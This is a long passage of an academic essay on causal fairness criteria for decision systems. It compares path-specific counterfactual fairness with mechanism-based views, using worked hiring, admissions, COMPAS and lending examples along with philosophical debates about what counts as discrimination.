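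Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, studied how fairness verdicts change with the assumptions given to a causal discovery algorithm. They repeatedly resampled their data, collected all the graphs the algorithm found, and tested a classifier under each. They counted all paths from the protected attribute as unfair.

In a simulation with a protected attribute and two other variables, changing the attribute made an average of about 21% of unfavourable predictions favourable. That average assumed nothing about the causal graph, and the share ranged from zero to 60% or more across graphs. Assuming that the attribute came first in the causal order raised the average to almost 60%. Assuming instead that there was no arrow from the attribute to one of the other variables lowered it to below 1%. An auditor could therefore reach opposite conclusions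 about the same classifier by making different assumptions about a single arrow.

The same thing can happen with real data. US courts have used COMPAS, a commercial tool, to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, and researchers often use a set of Florida court records that includes its scores. Valério and colleagues trained their own classifiers to predict reoffending from these records, without using race as an input. They assumed that race, age and sex came before criminal history and that there were no hidden common causes. Under these assumptions, changing a defendant's race from white to African-American turned between 27% and 42% of the "will not reoffend" predictions into "will reoffend", depending on the classifier. The results hardly varied between causal graphs, but all the graphs shared those two assumptions.

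Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, used the same records to examine the COMPAS scores themselves, allowing for hidden common causes. They combined the FCI algorithm with background knowledge and obtained a graph with no causal path from race to the score. On that graph, COMPAS satisfies path-specific counterfactual fairness with respect to race, whichever paths one considers unfair.

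African-American defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to receive a high score. Rho and colleagues attribute the whole gap to a spurious effect, which they estimate at 23 to 28 points. They argue that this effect should count as unfair even though it does not arise through a causal path from race to the score.

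## How can a mechanism discriminate when no unfair path starts at the protected attribute?

Rho and colleagues' objection to the COMPAS scores still concerned a difference between racial groups. Tang and colleagues go further and argue that a process can discriminate in places that have little to do with the protected attribute. That is why they ask what would have happened if a local mechanism had behaved differently, where path-specific fairness asks what would have happened if a variable had taken another value. To see how the two questions differ, take a process with a protected attribute A, some other characteristic C, a mediator M and a decision Y:

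- M = f(A, C, U_M)
- Y = g(A, M, U_Y)

We can examine the effect of a variable A by changing its value in one or both equations, but to examine the mechanism f, we might replace it with f*, a version that responds to its inputs only in ways we can justify.

The answers largely agree if an equation's fault is that it responds to A. In the hiring model, the employer gave men two extra points. Changing a woman's sex in that equation raises her score by two points, while deleting the bonus lowers every man's score by two. Either way, we learn that the bonus puts women two points behind. But an equation can also respond unfairly to C, and we learn little or nothing about that response by changing A.

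Tang and colleagues conclude that the fault can lie in "any local causal mechanism responsible for problematic aspects" of the process. The faulty arrow need not be on an unfair path from the protected attribute to the decision.

In practice, the contrast is less sharp than the two questions suggest. When nobody knows what a justified version of a mechanism would look like, Tang and colleagues also repair it by changing its inputs. But they will do this for any faulty arrow, whereas the path-specific definitions change only the protected attribute.

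### When one link of the path is at fault

In the simplified Berkeley model, English sets a higher standard than engineering (70 against 50), and the path through department results in admission rates of 34% for women and 42% for men.

Suppose we judge this path unfair. The fault could be in the arrow from sex to department, if the schools are to blame, or in the arrow from department to admission, if the university keeps English short of places out of prejudice. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (Chiappa and Isaac, 2019) describes both possibilities, since society may discourage women from applying to certain departments, or a college may lower admission rates in the departments that women choose.

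The path-specific effect is eight percentage points in both cases, but the remedies have different results:

| Change | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 42% |
| Treat women as men along the path | 42% | 42% |
| Schools stop steering girls away from mathematics | 42% | 42% |
| English adopts engineering's standard | 50% | 50% |

Treating women as men along the path gives the right admission rates if the schools are at fault. If the university is at fault, this correction leaves the admission rates of both sexes eight points lower than they would be under a fair standard (assuming the university can provide the places). It also does not help a woman with a mathematical inclination of 30 and an application of quality 60, who meets engineering's standard but whom English would reject whatever her sex.

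People who use the path criterion can still examine a path link by link. Chiappa and Isaac, who assume modularity, judge each arrow in the admissions example separately. Chiappa also distinguishes arrows that create unfairness from arrows that only pass it on, but the correction still changes only the attribute's value in the equations where it appears. It can therefore repair a fault in the arrow from sex to department, but not one in the arrow from department to admission.

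Labeling the whole path can also hide which link someone has examined. When Kusner and colleagues accepted the Berkeley gap as a result of applicants' own choices, they judged only the first arrow. That judgment could be right even if the university had no good reason to make English harder to enter.

### A rule that rewards height

The path criterion at least detects that something is wrong in the Berkeley example, but height is a harder case. Tang and colleagues call it a neutral fact that men are taller than women on average. They say that if a process favours tall people without good reason, the fault starts at height, not at sex.

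Their abstract example has the same structure. The protected attribute affects a variable X₁, which affects X₄, which affects the decision. Only the middle arrow, from X₁ to X₄, is unfair. It lies on a causal path from the attribute, but that path begins with a harmless step, so they do not mark the whole path as unfair.

Suppose men average 178 cm and women 165 cm, and an employer hiring for a desk job gives one point for every centimetre above 160. A woman of average height gets 5 points and a man of average height gets 18. If we label the path from sex through height to the score as unfair, the score violates the criterion, because treating the woman as a man along this path makes her 13 cm taller and raises her score from 5 to 18.

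The same rule also affects people whom this correction does not help:

| Applicant | Points under the rule | Points if we treat women as men | Points without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 165 cm | 5 | 18 | 0 |
| Man, 165 cm | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Woman, 178 cm | 18 | 31 | 0 |
| Man, 178 cm | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The man of 165 cm is as far behind the average man as the average woman is, and for the same reason, but he keeps his 5 points. By the counterfactual test, his sex helped him, because as a woman he would have been 152 cm tall and got no points. The woman of 178 cm already benefited from the rule, and the correction gives her another 13 points.

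The employer could also satisfy the criterion by dropping the rule or by subtracting 13 cm from every man's height. The subtraction would leave the man of 165 cm with nothing. Each of these changes removes the effect of sex, but only dropping the rule removes the bias against short people.

If men and women were equally tall, there would be no arrow from sex to height. An audit for sex would then find no effect to label fair or unfair, but short people would lose as many points as before.

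The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry discusses a similar policy, under which an employer fires everyone shorter than 5′10″ (about 178 cm). Many philosophers would call this indirect discrimination against women, because it harms them more than men without mentioning sex. According to the entry, it is unclear whether a short man fired under the policy also suffers indirect discrimination. The entry also considers a world in which every woman is below the limit and every man is above it. Some philosophers think the policy would then be a third kind of discrimination, neither direct nor indirect. So how the same rule is classified can depend on how tall men and women are.

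It is reasonable to say that sex discrimination is about how a rule affects women and men, and one could defend this result on that ground. But that does not address the short man's complaint that the employer had no good reason to care about height.

### A penalty for an accent

The height rule is at least a link in a path from sex to the score. A faulty mechanism can also feed into such a path from outside. Suppose interviewers give men two extra points and take six points off anyone with a certain regional accent, which makes no difference to how well people do the job. Men and women are equally likely to have the accent. With A = 1 for men and C = 1 for people with the accent, the interview score is:

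I = 50 + 2A − 6C + U

The employer hires everyone who scores at least 50. The interview score lies on the path from sex to hiring, but the accent penalty does not, because sex does not influence accent.

A woman with the accent and U = 3 scores 47, and the employer rejects her. As a man she would have scored 49, which is still too low. Without the accent penalty she would have scored 53 and got the job.

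An audit for sex finds that being a woman lowers her score by two points. It would find the same effect whether the accent penalty were zero or 60. Once the employer stops giving men a bonus, the audit finds no effect, and the hiring process satisfies path-specific counterfactual fairness with respect to sex, although the woman still scores 47.

The algebra shows why. Tang and colleagues use a linear model from earlier work, with a protected attribute A, a separate cause C, two mediators M and L, and an outcome Y. Each arrow has a weight, which says how much the effect changes for each unit of the cause. If the direct path and the paths that start with A → M are unfair, the unfair effect of A is:

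(A → Y) + (A → M) × [(M → Y) + (M → L) × (L → Y)]

Each term in round brackets is the weight of that arrow. In the earlier example with experience and certificates, this came to 2 + 1 × (3 + 1 × 1) = 6 points. In the full model, C also has arrows to M, L and Y, but the formula includes none of their weights. When Tang and colleagues apply a similar model to the Adult census data, C stands for age and native country. In such a linear model, a heavy penalty for being born in a particular country would not change the measured effect of sex.

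### Auditing for more attributes

One reply is that the auditor chose the wrong attribute. If we are worried about height, we can treat height as the protected attribute and ask how many points the 165 cm man would have got if he had been 178 cm tall. He would have got 13 more, even if men and women were equally tall. Likewise, an audit for accent finds the six-point penalty. The path criterion therefore works in both cases if the auditor chooses the right attribute.

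It works less well for the English department. If we treated the choice of department as the attribute, we would find that an applicant with a quality of 60 would have got into engineering, but we would also flag every other difference between departments' standards, and some departments have good reasons to be more selective. To find out whether English has a good reason, we need to examine the mechanism and ask why the department's standard is higher.

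In practice, an auditor can test for accent only if someone has thought of it and recorded it. The mechanism view has the same problem, because nobody can correct an arrow that is missing from their model. Also, if any input to any equation can become a protected attribute, the list of attributes becomes a list of suspected mechanisms. The criterion then detects the unfair treatment but no longer depends on the idea that discrimination starts with traits like sex and race.

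Some inputs are conditions that people in the same place or institution share, such as school funding and pollution, rather than attributes of individuals. Tang, London and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, reject treating these conditions as "just another" sensitive attribute. Standard causal models assume that changing one person's attributes does not affect anyone else, but changing one person's income also changes the economic make-up of the neighbourhood, which can affect the neighbours.

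They also give examples of what an audit by race and sex would miss. In California, the median annual income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. This gap is not very surprising, since the deprivation index itself measures socio-economic disadvantage. Their medical example is more informative. In a US healthcare system that used one screening guideline everywhere, White women in poor areas had their first breast cancer screening over three years later, on average, than White women in rich areas. The records do not show why, but transport and access to care are possible reasons.

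Elsewhere in the paper, they prove a result that resembles the case of the short man. In their model of college admissions, applicants' preparation depends on whether they come from a rich or a poor region. Race makes no further difference, but minority applicants are more concentrated in the poor region. If a college responds with a racial quota, non-minority applicants from the poor region can face a higher bar than minority applicants from the rich one, because the quota is based on race while the disadvantage in the model comes from the region.

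A defender of path-specific fairness might answer that regional conditions are part of the effect of race, because race influences where people live. Tang and colleagues reply that changing a person's race in a model is different from improving the schools in a region. That seems right, but they overstate the point when they say race is not a plausible cause of such conditions. Their own example of redlining, in which US housing policy steered Black families into particular neighbourhoods, shows that race can determine which conditions a person faces.

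### Is arbitrary treatment discrimination?

A defender of the path criterion can also agree that the accent penalty is arbitrary but deny that it is discrimination. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) sets out the usual causal view that someone suffers direct racial discrimination only if she is treated worse than others because of her race. It applies the same idea to gender and religion. On this view, an audit for sex discrimination is right to ignore the accent penalty, because the penalty is not sex discrimination.

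This leaves the question of which traits can be grounds for discrimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts by defining discrimination generically as disadvantaging someone because of a trait they have. If any trait counts, it is possible to discriminate against people born in pink hospitals. But some arbitrary treatment does not seem to be discrimination. An employer who hires only relatives, or who tosses a coin to choose between applicants, is not picking the best person for the job, yet people would not usually say the rejected applicants suffered discrimination.

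The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen restricts the concept to socially salient traits, which affect how people treat one another in many areas of life. Race, sex and religion are salient in this sense, while eye colour and star sign are not. Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Wrongful Discrimination*, holds that merely differentiating between people is not wrongful, but that differentiating between socially salient groups is wrongful in many cases.

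Height and accent are hard to classify. Accents often reveal a person's ethnicity, class or country of origin. When they do, a causal path runs from that trait through accent to the interview score, and an ordinary path-specific audit for that trait can find it. Height is more doubtful, though it may be salient enough if people favour the tall at work, in politics and in dating. The colour of the hospital where someone was born is clearly not salient enough, but an employer could penalise that too.

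Other philosophers reject the restriction. Thomsen (2013), in *But Some Groups Are More Equal Than Others*, argues that limiting discrimination to particular groups is morally arbitrary. In a 2011 draft, he says it is not obvious why firing someone for having three syllables in their first name should be any less serious, other things being equal, than firing them for being black, Muslim or gay. He also doubts that ordinary language supports the restriction, because he thinks few people would object if he said that an employer who fired him for having a name beginning with F had discriminated against him.

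Thomsen considers two ways to defend a list of special traits and finds neither convincing. The first is that some traits are special in themselves, perhaps because people cannot change them. One difficulty is that people can change their religion or marital status, and these are common grounds for discrimination. The second is that social context makes some traits matter, since treating people badly on the basis of race or sex does additional harm.

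The social context deserves more weight than this, because other things are rarely equal. A person who loses a job because of race may well meet the same prejudice elsewhere, and each rejection adds to a pattern that keeps a whole group worse off, whereas someone rejected because of the syllables in their name can expect the next employer not to care. This is a good reason to consider racial discrimination worse and to audit for it first, but it does not show that the person rejected for their name has no complaint.

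Part of the disagreement is about what "discrimination" means. In *Discrimination Through the Lens of Philosophy of Science*, Weinberger (2024) distinguishes narrow notions of discrimination, which concern socially salient categories, from broad ones, which concern unfairness, arbitrariness or inequality. Tang and colleagues used a broad notion in 2023, when they wrote of discrimination based on height and accent. In their 2025 paper, they associate discrimination with sensitive attributes and call the effects of social conditions "structural injustice" instead.

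Anyone who keeps the narrow meaning of "discrimination" has to accept that a hiring process can pass an audit for every protected attribute and still reject people for no good reason. Passing the audit is evidence that applicants did not lose out because of those attributes, but it should not reassure an applicant whose accent may count against them. Anyone who uses the word this way also has to accept that the height rule would stop being sex discrimination if men and women were equally tall, even though it would treat each short person the same way.

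Anyone who prefers the broad meaning needs a way to decide, for every arrow in the model, which responses are unjustified, and a list of protected attributes does not provide one. They must either count nepotism and coin-tossing as discrimination or explain how these differ from it.

They also have to explain why the height rule is a particular problem for women. Suppose heights within each sex follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 cm, and half of men but only about 3% of women reach 178 cm. If we ask only whether an employer has a good reason to require that height, this policy looks no worse than one that excludes men and women equally, but the path criterion distinguishes the two.

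## Does a path-specific effect show how biased a mechanism is?

The mechanism in the first hiring model was easier to assess than the accent penalty because it responded to the protected attribute itself and gave every man the same two extra points. But a bias can also depend on something else about the applicant, such as their qualifications. The average direct effect then depends partly on how many applicants are qualified, so it doesn't measure the bias alone.

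In *Path-Specific Effects* (2019), the philosopher Naftali Weinberger treats direct and indirect effects as answers to a narrow question about what a particular change in the cause would do if only some of the paths passed it on. *Path-Specific Discrimination* (2022) applies this to race. A change from black to white and a change from white to black have different effects, so Weinberger considers it ambiguous to talk about a path's "contribution" to a gap.

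### One hiring rule, two direct effects

Here is an invented employer whose bias affects only qualified applicants:

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are qualified | 70% | 30% |
| Hiring rate if qualified | 80% | 40% |
| Hiring rate if unqualified | 20% | 20% |
| Overall hiring rate | 62% | 26% |

The total gap is 36 percentage points. Suppose there are no hidden common causes, so race affects hiring only directly and through qualifications. Pearl showed that the natural direct effect is then a weighted average of controlled direct effects:

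Direct effect = Σₘ [P(hired | new race, m) − P(hired | old race, m)] × P(m | old race)

The part in square brackets describes the hiring rule at each level of qualification, m. The last part describes the applicants we start with.

- From black to white, the effect is 40 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 12 points.
- From white to black, it is −40 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = −28 points.

The rule is the same in both calculations. The second figure is larger because more white applicants are qualified, and the bias affects only qualified applicants.

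Both figures are averages. The direct effect is 40 points for a black applicant we already know is qualified, and zero for an unqualified one. The individual version of the criterion therefore describes this employer more accurately than the group version.

But auditors often work with averages. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, report direct discrimination if the average direct effect is above a threshold, and they give five points as an example from British law. Our employer's effect is 12 points, so it would fail that test. If it used the same rule in a city where only 10% of black applicants were qualified, the effect would be four points and it would pass. Zhang and colleagues run their test in both directions, but only to catch discrimination against either group. They count only gains above the threshold,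 so they would not count the 28 points that white applicants would lose if the employer treated them as black.

Different rules can also produce the same effect. A second employer might lower every black applicant's chance of being hired by 12 percentage points, qualified or not. With the original applicants, the black-to-white effect is 12 points for both employers, but the second hires 68% of qualified black applicants and the first hires only 40%.

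There is no settled convention about which group to start with. In his hiring example, Pearl starts with men and asks how their hiring rate would change if employers treated their applications as women's. Weinberger starts with a black applicant and asks whether she would have been more likely to get the job if she had not been black but had the same qualifications. For our employer, the effect is 28 points starting with the advantaged group and 12 points starting with the disadvantaged group. Weinberger's version naturally suits a rejected applicant's complaint, but someone who wants to know how much white applicants benefit from the rule needs to start with white applicants.

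### Shares that do not add up

The indirect effect has the same problem. To calculate it from black to white, we give black applicants the white applicants' qualifications but have the employer still treat them as black. This raises the share who are qualified by 40 points. Under the employer's rule for black applicants, a qualification adds 20 points, so the effect is 0.4 × 20 = 8 points.

The direct and indirect effects add up to 20 points, but the gap is 36. The other 16 points appear only when both changes happen together, because being treated as white is worth 40 points to each additional qualified person.

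For a change from white to black, the direct effect is a loss of 28 points and the indirect effect is a loss of 24. Their sum, 52, is larger than the total effect. A qualified white applicant loses much of her advantage if she loses either her qualification or her favourable treatment, so adding the two effects counts some of the loss twice. Weinberger describes the extreme case, in which either path alone would be enough to produce the whole outcome.

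To get a sum of 36, we have to combine a direct effect in one direction with an indirect effect in the other. It may help to think of two reforms, one that ends the employer's bias and one that gives black applicants the same qualifications as white applicants. Together they close the gap, but what each one achieves depends on which comes first:

| Order | Closed by ending the bias | Closed by equal qualifications |
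|---|---|---|
| Employer first | 12 points | 24 points |
| Qualifications first | 28 points | 8 points |

The employer could say that its bias accounts for a third of the gap, and its critics could say more than three quarters, without either making an arithmetic error.

Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, gives a similar example of a training programme that helps students directly and also encourages them to do homework. The programme raises the pass rate by 46 percentage points. Its direct effect is 32 points, and its effect through homework alone is 3.5 points. Pearl says that about 30% of the improvement is "owed to" homework, because that much would disappear if the programme did not encourage it. He says that the extra homework without the programme would "explain" only about 7%.

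Some researchers define the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect. The two then sum to the total, but Pearl objects that they describe changes in opposite directions and are hard to compare. In economics, Bohren and colleagues use this kind of split. They measure direct discrimination with the advantaged group's characteristics and "systemic" discrimination under the disadvantaged group's treatment. *Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* (2024) applies it to earnings. For our employer, the split gives 28 + 8, although 12 + 24 has the same total.

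The problem gets worse with more mediators. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) considers four, and warns that the natural effects through them overlap and do not add up to the total. Changing the paths one after another gives pieces that do add up, but the size of each piece can then depend on the order, as it did with the two reforms.

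*Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (Plečko, 2024) proposes reporting the interaction as a separate term and testing whether it differs significantly from zero. For our employer, this gives 12 + 8 + 16 = 36, where 16 is the interaction. (The formula in the paper's introduction gives the interaction the opposite sign, which would make the sum wrong.) Reporting the interaction separately is more informative than choosing an order without disclosing it. But we still can't tell whether to blame the 16 points on the employer or on whoever caused the difference in qualifications, because those points arise only when both contribute.

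*Causal Mediation*, a preprint on the same problem, recommends giving up on shares and choosing whichever effect answers the question at hand. That seems right. We can calculate from these equations that the gap would shrink by 12 points if this employer stopped discriminating tomorrow, but not how much of the gap is the employer's fault.

### When earlier exclusion hides the bias

Now suppose training colleges have refused to admit black students, so no black applicant is qualified. The employer has not changed its rule. It now hires 20% of black applicants and still 62% of white applicants, so the gap has grown to 42 points.

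The direct effect from black to white is now 40 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. Treating every black applicant as white would change nothing, since the employer treats unqualified people alike. Chiappa's version of the criterion allows us to take white applicants as the baseline. If we do, and count only the direct path as unfair, the employer satisfies the criterion for every black applicant. But it would hire a qualified black applicant at half the rate of a qualified white one.

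As with Pearl's aspirin patient, the effect depends on a condition that never occurs in the situation we start from. So this employer looks less biased the more thoroughly others have excluded black people from qualifying.

Fair admissions to the training colleges would not close the gap. Even if black applicants became as well qualified as white applicants, the employer would hire 34% of them, and a gap of 28 points would remain. But someone who reads that the direct effect is zero may conclude that qualifications explain all 42 points and that fair admissions would be enough.

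Unlike the accent penalty, this bias lies on the unfair path itself, because race is a direct input to the hiring equation. Weinberger points out that one variable can be a direct cause of another without having a direct effect on it. Being a direct cause only requires an arrow from one variable to the other, whereas the direct effect is how much difference a particular change makes.

*Path-Specific Discrimination* raises the question of whether discrimination is linked to paths or to path-specific effects, a question Weinberger says others have neglected. In the case of the excluded applicants, the employer discriminates if discrimination is linked to the path, because there is an arrow from race to hiring, but not if it is linked to the black-to-white effect. Looking for the arrow gives the more plausible verdict on this rule, but we need the equation to see how large the bias is and whom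 it favours.

### Looking in both directions, or at each level

A defender of the path criterion can reply that the auditor should also start with white applicants. The direct effect from white to black is still a loss of 28 points, and a qualified white applicant's chance would fall from 80% to 40% if the employer treated her as black. Kusner and colleagues' definition applies to people with any value of the protected attribute, so a path-specific version of it would detect this. Plečko's interaction term would also detect it, because the 42 points would divide into a direct effect of zero, an indirect effect of 14 and an interaction of 28.

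This is a good reply if the auditor knows the hiring rule, but it fails if the auditor has only the employer's records. All of these figures except the zero depend on how often the employer would hire qualified black applicants, and there have never been any. The records would look the same if the employer had no bias and would hire 80% of them.

Another option is to report the controlled direct effect at each level of qualification. For our employer, this effect is 40 points for qualified applicants and zero for unqualified ones, both before and after the exclusion. These figures describe the rule and do not depend on who applies, so they come closest to measuring the mechanism's bias.

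Weinberger objects that there are as many controlled effects as there are values of the mediator, with no guidance about which ones matter. This is manageable when the mediator has two values, but real applicants differ in their education, experience and test results. An employer might favour white applicants at some combinations of these and black applicants at others, and somebody would have to decide which combinations count. There is also no controlled version of the indirect effect, so controlled effects cannot show whether an employer gives a particular qualification too much weight.

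The records also lack controlled effects at levels that nobody has reached. An auditor can measure these by testing the rule directly. If software makes the decision, the auditor can enter invented applications that differ only in race. If human recruiters make it, researchers can send fictitious applications with names that suggest a race. Weinberger notes in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that many such experiments change a signal of race rather than race itself.

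### Does discrimination need a victim?

A defender could instead accept that the effect is zero. On the causal view in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, direct discrimination requires someone to be treated worse because of race, and after the exclusion no black applicant is. The employer rejects 80% of them, but it would have rejected the same share if they had been white. So the training colleges have wronged these applicants, but the employer has not, or at least not yet.

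This is a reasonable account of who has a complaint against whom. If a court had to decide what the employer owes the people it has already rejected, a direct effect of zero would be evidence that it owes them nothing for direct discrimination.

This view is less convincing as an account of the employer's rule. Suppose one black woman qualifies abroad and applies. The employer gives her a 40% chance where a white applicant would have had 80%, so on this view the employer starts to discriminate when she applies, although its way of making decisions has not changed. It is more natural to say that the rule was biased all along and that she is the first person it has harmed. A regulator who wants to prevent that harm has to examine the rule before she applies, when the black-to-white effect is still zero.

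## What if the discrimination happened to a person's parents or ancestors?

The training colleges turned away the same people who later applied to the employer, so there was a causal path from the applicants' race to the hiring decision, through the qualifications they could not get. If the colleges had excluded only the applicants' parents, there might be no such path.

Suppose that lenders used to refuse mortgages to many families from a racial minority, and that families who could not buy a home built up little wealth. Today 60% of majority families hold some wealth, but only 30% of minority families do. A bank now lends to their grown-up children, and accepts applicants only if their family has wealth to fall back on. It never looks at race. With P for the parents' race, A for the applicant's race, F for family wealth and Y for the bank's decision, the equations are:

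- A = P
- F = f(P, U_F)
- Y = F

To find the effect of an applicant's race, we replace the first equation and keep the other two. Her family's wealth and the decision stay the same. No arrow leads out of A, so every path-specific effect of her race is zero, and the bank satisfies path-specific counterfactual fairness however we label the paths. But it accepts 60% of majority applicants and 30% of minority applicants.

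In one sense this verdict is right. If majority parents adopted a minority child, the bank would judge her by their wealth, so the parents' race is what matters here. But by the same reasoning, the bank could ask for an applicant's mother's race, reject the applicant because of it, and still be counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues prove that a decision is counterfactually fair if it depends only on things the protected attribute does not influence, and an applicant's race does not influence her mother's race.

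### Protecting the parents' race as well

Kusner and colleagues recognize this problem and attribute it to the list of protected attributes, not the definition. They argue that if we protect a person's race, we should normally protect the mother's race too, because it is a cause of the child's. They say a list has "ancestral closure" if it includes all the causes of its members, and the causes of those causes.

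If we treat the parents' race as the protected attribute, the effect includes the path P → F → Y. If minority parents had been treated as majority parents were, 60% of their families would hold wealth instead of 30%, so the effect is 30 percentage points, the whole gap.

The answer is less certain for an individual. If the lenders' discrimination never made a family richer, then 30% of minority families have wealth despite it, 30% have none but would have had wealth without it, and 40% would have had none either way. A rejected minority applicant belongs to one of the last two groups, so the chance that the bank would have accepted her without the discrimination is 30/70, or about 43%.

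Adding the parents may not be enough. If lenders discriminated only against the grandparents, and the parents just inherited less, changing the parents' race makes no difference, and the same problem arises one generation earlier. The list of people whose race is changed has to go back at least as far as the discrimination does.

Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual fairness requires ancestral closure. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness*, read it as an explicit requirement and say that most published causal graphs assume it. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that it was "never a fundamental property". Silva co-wrote the original paper, and says he and his co-authors added the passage on ancestral closure after a discussion with reviewers and worded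 it confusingly. He argues that choosing the protected attributes is a value judgement that must be made outside the definition.

Silva is right about the definition, so the definition alone cannot settle the lending case. Somebody has to decide whether an applicant's claim to equal treatment covers her parents' race, and they could also decide to protect family wealth itself. *Fair Enough?* quotes the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination on grounds that include "social origin", "property" and "birth", although it does not bind private companies directly. An audit for family wealth would flag the bank's rule, but it would do so equally for a majority applicant whose parents had never faced discrimination.

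In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) object that ancestral closure is "a very stringent requirement", because auditors would have to measure all the ancestors of a protected attribute. They tested whether race was independent of age and sex in the COMPAS court records, and whether sex was independent of age and race in the Adult census data. All four tests rejected independence (p < 0.001), and neither dataset records the factors that might explain the associations.

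These tests are weaker evidence than they look. With nearly 49,000 people in Adult, even a small association would be statistically significant. The associations may also come from who ends up in the data, for example if police arrest people of different races at different ages, rather than from a common ancestor. But the practical objection doesn't depend on the tests, since neither dataset records how anyone treated these people's parents.

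### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Another approach leaves the ancestors unmeasured and works out how much of the gap the causal paths fail to explain. Plečko and Bareinboim use a template for this called the Standard Fairness Model, which sorts the variables into four groups:

- The protected attribute.
- Mediators, which the attribute may influence.
- Confounders, which the attribute does not influence but which may affect the mediators and the outcome.
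- The outcome.

A two-headed arrow between the attribute and the confounders represents the unspecified history that links them. The template assumes no other hidden common causes between the groups of variables. The auditor doesn't need to know how the mediators affect one another, or how the confounders do, because Plečko and Bareinboim prove that these details make no difference to the average effects. In the lending example, family wealth is a confounder, and the two-headed arrow replaces the parents' race and the lenders.

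Zhang and Bareinboim split the gap between two groups into three parts, using what they call the causal explanation formula. It is easiest to follow as a series of acceptance rates:

1. Start with the minority's actual rate.
2. Treat minority applicants as majority applicants in the decision equation only. The change in the rate is the direct effect.
3. Treat them as majority applicants in the equations for the mediators too. The further change is the indirect effect.
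4. Compare the result with the majority's actual rate. Any remaining difference is the spurious effect, because we have already changed everything that the applicants' own race influences.

In symbols, with a₁ for the minority, a₀ for the majority and y for acceptance:

P(y | a₁) − P(y | a₀) = SE + IE − DE

- SE = P(Y(a₀) = y | a₁) − P(y | a₀)
- IE = P(Y(a₀, M(a₁)) = y | a₁) − P(Y(a₀) = y | a₁)
- DE = P(Y(a₀, M(a₁)) = y | a₁) − P(y | a₁)

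The direct effect is subtracted because it measures what the minority would gain from a change of race, while the other two terms measure what the minority loses. For the bank, the four rates are 30%, 30%, 30% and 60%, so the formula gives −30 = −30 + 0 − 0.

Suppose the bank is less strict about wealth but also biased. It accepts 90% of majority applicants with family wealth and 40% of those without. Minority applicants' chances are 10 points lower in both cases. The rates are 45%, 55%, 55% and 70%, and the formula gives −25 = −15 + 0 − 10. An audit of the paths from the applicant's race would detect the 10-point gap but miss the 15-point gap.

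We can calculate the spurious effect from the bank's present records. Without mediators, and with z for family wealth, it is:

SE = Σ_z P(y | a₀, z) × [P(z | a₁) − P(z | a₀)]

This applies the bank's rule for majority applicants to the difference in family wealth between the groups. For the biased bank, the result is 0.9 × (0.3 − 0.6) + 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.4) = −0.15. The calculation doesn't require any information about the lenders.

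### What a spurious effect proves

Zhang and Bareinboim call the spurious part "spurious discrimination", but their main example involves no obvious wrong. A company hires only highly educated people, in a society where education makes people less religious. They stipulate that hiring on education is legitimate. In a simulation with 5,000 samples, the company hires every non-believer and no believers. The direct and indirect effects are zero, so the entire hiring gap is spurious. The pattern is the same as in the lending example, but here nobody mistreated the applicants' ancestors.

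The bank's records would also fit a history in which no lender ever discriminated, but many minority families had recently arrived from a poorer country. If 30% of minority families held wealth, the spurious effect would again be 30 points. To tell the two histories apart, we need evidence of how family wealth came about, such as how lenders treated mortgage applicants with similar incomes.

A spurious effect of zero also doesn't show that the past was fair. Suppose minority families saved more, so 80% of them would have held wealth, but discrimination by lenders reduced that to 60%, the same share as for majority families. The spurious effect would then disappear, even though a quarter of the minority families that would have held wealth had none because of discrimination.

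In real data, the spurious effect may have little to do with ancestors. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) estimates that the spurious effect of race in the COMPAS records is 2.6 percentage points, about 85% of which comes from age. An age difference between groups of defendants is not in itself evidence that anyone discriminated against their families.

The size of the spurious effect also depends on how the auditor classifies the variables. For COMPAS, Plečko and Bareinboim treat a defendant's earlier offences as mediators, so racial differences that arise through the criminal record count as indirect effects. If an auditor assumed instead that race does not influence the record, the same differences would count as spurious.

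If the auditor has sorted the variables correctly, a large spurious effect shows that the gap would remain even if the bank ignored applicants' race. The bank could instead give minority applicants an advantage. Zhang and Bareinboim call such a policy "narrowly tailored" if the advantage is no larger than the gap that remains from other sources. In the original example, the bank could raise the minority's acceptance rate by up to 30 points, which would mean accepting up to three in seven of the minority applicants it now rejects.

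But the bank would then be using the applicant's race, and the direct effect would go from zero to 30 points in the minority's favour. If we count the direct path as unfair, the bank satisfies path-specific fairness with the gap in place and would violate it by closing the gap.

### A wider meaning of race

A third answer is to define race more broadly. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, discuss treating the effect of race as the joint effect of a person's physical appearance, their parents' appearance, their genetic background and their cultural context. Under this definition, the parents' appearance, which the lenders in the example responded to, is part of the applicant's race. The path through family wealth therefore starts at the applicant's race, and the 30 points are part of its effect.

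VanderWeele and Robinson call this the stronger interpretation because it needs stronger assumptions. We have to be able to imagine changing all these things and to control for whatever else might explain the outcome. Some people doubt that it makes sense to imagine changing even a person's own race. The result is also hard to use, because one number combines the effects of the applicant's appearance, what lenders did to her parents and the culture she grew up in.

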